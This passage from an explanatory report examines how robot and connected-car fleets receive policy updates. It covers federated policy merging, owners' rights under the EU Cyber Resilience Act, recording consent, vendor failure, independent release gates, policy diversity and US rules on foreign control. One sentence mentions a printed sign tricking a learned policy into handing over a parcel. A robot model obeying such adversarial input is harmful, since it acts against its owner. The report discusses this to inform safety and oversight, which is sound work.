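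4. Each of these robots rounds the result to a true order, with every unit in exactly one position.
5. The server averages the reordered policies to make a better reference, and steps 3 and 4 begin again.

The final average is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(\theta_i)$$

where P_i is the reordering for robot *i*. The policies in these experiments have a memory of earlier moments, so the connections that carry this memory have to move with their units.

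On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, one merged policy did well on nearly all of them, and FLEET-MERGE beat earlier merging methods by more than 50%. Merging less often, or with fewer robots at a time, lowered performance only gradually. Training on pooled data still performed best. Sharing weights takes megabytes a day, while sharing recordings can take terabytes, which matters for robots on slow connections. On real robots, however, Wang and colleagues offered only demonstrations of tool use.

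There is still little later evidence from real robots. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) tested a more elaborate method, PolicyWeave, on a real arm that stacked blocks, placed cups and did two other tasks. It tested simpler, fixed merges only in simulation, and all its policies came from the same base policy. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), averaging the original and retrained versions of a policy made it better at handling new conditions and preserved more of its old skills, which could help a customer who retrains a supplier's policy.

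The company that merges the policies still needs some recordings from the sites to choose a good merge. *χ0* (2026) compares several ways of weighting the policies and picks among them using recordings of robots recovering from mistakes, since ordinary recordings may not show how a merged policy copes with unfamiliar situations.

The advantage of policy merging for customers is that a site can keep using the policy it trained if the merged one is worse, whereas a customer who only receives updates has to go back to the previous version. If many sites kept their own policies, fewer robots would share a fault, but each site would have to test and take responsibility for its own policy.

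### An owner's power to wait or refuse

Owners who don't train anything can still test an update on one robot, delay it, refuse it, or return to the earlier version, if the manufacturer has built in the option. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers to provide some of these options. It covers connected products, including robots but not ordinary cars, which have their own rules. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

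Under the Act, products should, where appropriate, install security updates automatically by default and let users turn this off or postpone an update for a time. Automatic installation isn't required in places such as factories, where a sudden update could disrupt work. Even there, the manufacturer must tell users about vulnerabilities and offer the fix without delay.

These rights cover security updates, which fix flaws that an attacker could use. The Act gives owners no general right to refuse a new policy because, for example, it makes the robot move faster. But it requires manufacturers to supply security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that owners can install one without the other.

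A fix for a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth code is easy to separate from other changes. This is much harder if the weakness is in the learned policy, for example if a printed sign can trick a robot into handing over a parcel. The company might have to retrain the policy, which could also change how the robot handles cartons, and an owner couldn't accept the fix without that change.

Staying on an old version may also become unsafe. Once a manufacturer releases a substantially modified version of its software, the Act lets it stop fixing vulnerabilities in older versions, provided users can move to the newest one free of charge and without extra costs for hardware or other software. An owner who prefers the old behaviour may eventually have to choose between a policy they dislike and one with known vulnerabilities.

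The sharpest conflict arises when an owner refuses an update that would prevent injuries. Suppose a chain of shops has 20 robots, and a person reaches across each robot's path twice a day. The current policy injures someone in 1 of every 10,000 such encounters, and an update removes the fault. If the chain waits 30 days to see how the update works elsewhere, it should expect 0.12 injuries from the old fault. Installing the update at once could introduce a new fault, and one that injured someone in 1 of every 1,000 encounters would be expected to cause 1.2 injuries in the same 30 days. Waiting is therefore safer only if the chance of such a fault is above 10%.

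The shop may not know either number, and the people at risk are mostly its customers. A reasonable rule would let owners refuse a safety fix only if they stop using the affected function. Manufacturers could make this easier by offering a temporary limit on speed or arm height in the fixed safety layer, which would reduce the danger without changing the learned policy.

Delaying updates slows the fleet's learning somewhat, because robots on an old version produce fewer examples of the new version's mistakes. But it also keeps a bad update from reaching every robot at once. Delays make it less clear who is answerable, although under EU liability law a manufacturer can't escape paying a victim merely because the shop postponed a correction.

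### Permission to record

A buyer can agree to let a robot record their home, but can't agree for a guest, a cleaner or a neighbour's child. Consent is also a problem in workplaces, because EU data-protection law requires it to be freely given, and data-protection authorities doubt that most employees can freely refuse their employer. Companies may rely on another legal ground, such as their legitimate interests, but then they have to weigh those interests against the workers' privacy.

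The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose. If a robot can already fold laundry without sending recordings from the home to the learner, the company could argue only weakly that the robot needs to send them because improvement is part of the product. It would be fairer to let owners choose separately whether their recordings are used for training, so that those who decline could still receive safety fixes.

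Withdrawing permission has a limited effect, because deleting a recording does not remove what the policy learned from it unless the company retrains the policy without that recording. Refusals can also make a policy worse for the people who refuse. If families with small children are the most likely to switch recording off, the robots will learn least about their homes. Companies could reduce this problem by paying volunteers from such households, which is better than making every customer's updates depend on consent.

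### When the updating company fails

Owners who depend on one company for updates also depend on its survival. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a robot companion for children that cost about $800 and relied on the company's cloud service to hold conversations. In December 2024, Embodied told owners that it was closing after a funding round had collapsed, and that the robots would stop working when the service ended. It later released OpenMoxie, software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement service on their own computers.

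The European Union law would help only partly in such a case. It requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, but a bankrupt company can't do this. The law also requires the company to warn users and the authorities before it closes, but not to keep its servers running or give anyone else the means to update the robots.

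A robot that runs its policy onboard may keep working after the company that updates it closes, but its faults would remain. To fix them, a successor would need the key that signs updates, the policy's weights, the training system and enough old recordings to keep retraining from erasing existing skills. Contracts could require an independent custodian to hold all of these and release them if the company fails. This would work better for the key and the software than for recordings from people's homes, since the people recorded may not have agreed to a transfer. The successor would also have to accept liability for the updates, because otherwise an injured person might have nobody to sue.

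### An outside release gate

An independent assessor could check each version before robots receive it. Robots can enforce this by accepting only files that both the operator and the assessor have signed. The assessor could block a version but couldn't change it or send one of its own.

Two existing rules come close to giving an outside assessor a veto over every update, but neither does. Where an outside body has assessed a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer should tell it about changes that might be a substantial modification. American officials can require annual outside assessments when they license restricted car technology.

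A useful assessor would keep some test cases secret so that the operator couldn't train for them. It would compare the new version with the old one at each kind of site, and look at near misses as well as successes. Its own trials would miss rare faults, so it would also need the operator's logs. It would add little if it saw only the operator's summary, and being able to choose recordings at random would make it much harder to mislead.

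Delay is the main drawback, and whether the assessor's review justifies it depends on how the operator already releases updates. In the earlier example of 3,000 robots, a serious fault caused six harmful events a day across the fleet. If five updates a year fix faults of this size, and the assessor takes two days over each, the delays allow 60 extra events a year. A bad update released to everyone at once caused 45 events, so the assessor would have to stop about one and a third of those a year to prevent as many events as the delays allow. When the operator released updates to 10% of the fleet first, a bad update caused only about seven events, so the assessor would have to stop nearly nine a year.

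An assessor is most valuable where an operator releases updates quickly and widely. Urgent fixes need a faster process. The operator could slow the robots down, or return them to an approved version, without waiting for the assessor's approval. For a new policy that fixes an urgent fault, the assessor could run a short test first and finish its review while the update is on a small part of the fleet.

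If an assessor had to approve each version before release, the fleet would lose little learning, because the learner can keep training while a version waits. Shared failures would become rarer, but every robot would still run the same policy, so a fault the assessor missed would affect all of them. If one assessor checked several companies, it could miss the same kinds of fault in all their fleets. The operator should remain fully liable for an approved version. Otherwise it could cite the approval when an injured person made a claim, and an assessor paid by the operator would have a strong commercial incentive to approve.

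### Different policies in one fleet

A company can limit shared failures more directly by running two different policies. In the earlier example, a shared fault with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance stopped all 3,000 cars about once every three years. If two independent policies each run 1,500 cars, and each has that same chance of a fault, half the fleet stops about twice as often as the whole fleet did before. The average number of stopped cars is the same, but a city has to deal with all 3,000 at once only about once in 2,700 years.

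Independence is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 programs from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same data have a similar problem. The image tests by Yan and colleagues imply that a network shared about three-quarters of its errors with another that differed only in its random starting values. Two robot policies would need different designs or training data for their errors to overlap much less.

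Running different policies on different robots doesn't help when a service they share fails. During San Francisco's blackout, cars running two different policies could still have waited in the same queue for remote attendants.

The operator would have to test both policies fully and fix many faults twice. It would also learn about rare faults more slowly, since each policy would run on half as many robots. Otherwise it could lose little learning, because both policies can train on the same recordings. One company would still be answerable for both policies, and it could compare them. If near misses rise under one policy but not the other on the same streets, the policy is the likely cause.

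Duan and colleagues went further and gave every site its own variant, sharing one part of the network and letting each site keep the rest. This raised SmolVLA's success rate from 75.3% to as much as 85.8%, but didn't improve the two larger policies. The server's copy scored 0% in every test because the shared part didn't work without a site's private part. An operator using this method would have no working common version to give a new customer or to restore after a bad update.

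### Control from abroad

A foreign government might be able to order a company to misuse its updates. This is one of the main concerns behind a US Commerce Department rule on connected cars that took effect on 17 March 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, 2025).

The bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law lets the authorities compel companies to cooperate with their security services, in some cases secretly. The authorities could order a company to hand over data or encryption keys, or to hide a backdoor in a software update. They could then collect information about American drivers or interfere with their cars remotely. China also requires companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government before fixing them, which could give state hackers access to unfixed flaws.

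The bureau considered six vehicle systems and restricted two. If a supplier is under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, the rule restricts its software for automated driving and its hardware and software for connecting a car to the outside world. Carmakers under such control also can't sell connected cars with these systems in the United States, even if the parts come from elsewhere. The software limits start with 2027 models and the hardware limits with 2030 models. The bureau left commercial vehicles out of the final rule. The rule also doesn't cover warehouse robots or humanoids, although a company that updates these robots could misuse its position in the same way.

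Critics called the rule protectionist, too broad and bad for consumer choice. The bureau replied that the rule covers only two systems and does not restrict suppliers from the rest of the world. It accepted that it had underestimated the cost of compliance, and now expects each company to spend about $57,000 to $77,000 at first on understanding the rule and checking its suppliers, not including the cost of replacing a supplier.

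The US connected-car rule reaches widely enough to affect Ford. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that the company asked for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus from China. Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, reports that Ford develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China. The article, which is from Chinese state media and draws on Reuters, describes a "complex and opaque licensing process". Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, was still describing Ford's request on 1 December.

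The bureau is right that whoever controls updates could do great damage, and that a carmaker's promise is worth little if its government can overrule it. But ownership is only part of the problem. In the SolarWinds attack, one of the bureau's own examples, Russian intelligence spread malware through an American company's software updates, so a ban on Russian suppliers wouldn't have stopped it. Protecting the signing key and checking each update matter whatever the company's nationality.

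The rule makes carmakers more clearly answerable for their suppliers, because carmakers must check them and declare compliance. It may reduce learning by keeping foreign driving systems, and what they learned elsewhere, off American roads. It does not address ordinary shared faults, since thousands of cars running the same American-made driving policy can still fail together.

Congress is considering a broader and more permanent ban, the Connected Vehicle Security Act. In July 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said the bill needed substantial revision (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). It stalled in September because Senator Rand Paul objected to its 15% limit on Chinese ownership, which could have applied to Mercedes-Benz, in which passive Chinese investors hold nearly 20% (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until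 after midterm elections*). On 3 December its sponsors announced an agreement between members of both parties and both chambers to ban connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, but it had not yet become law (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*).
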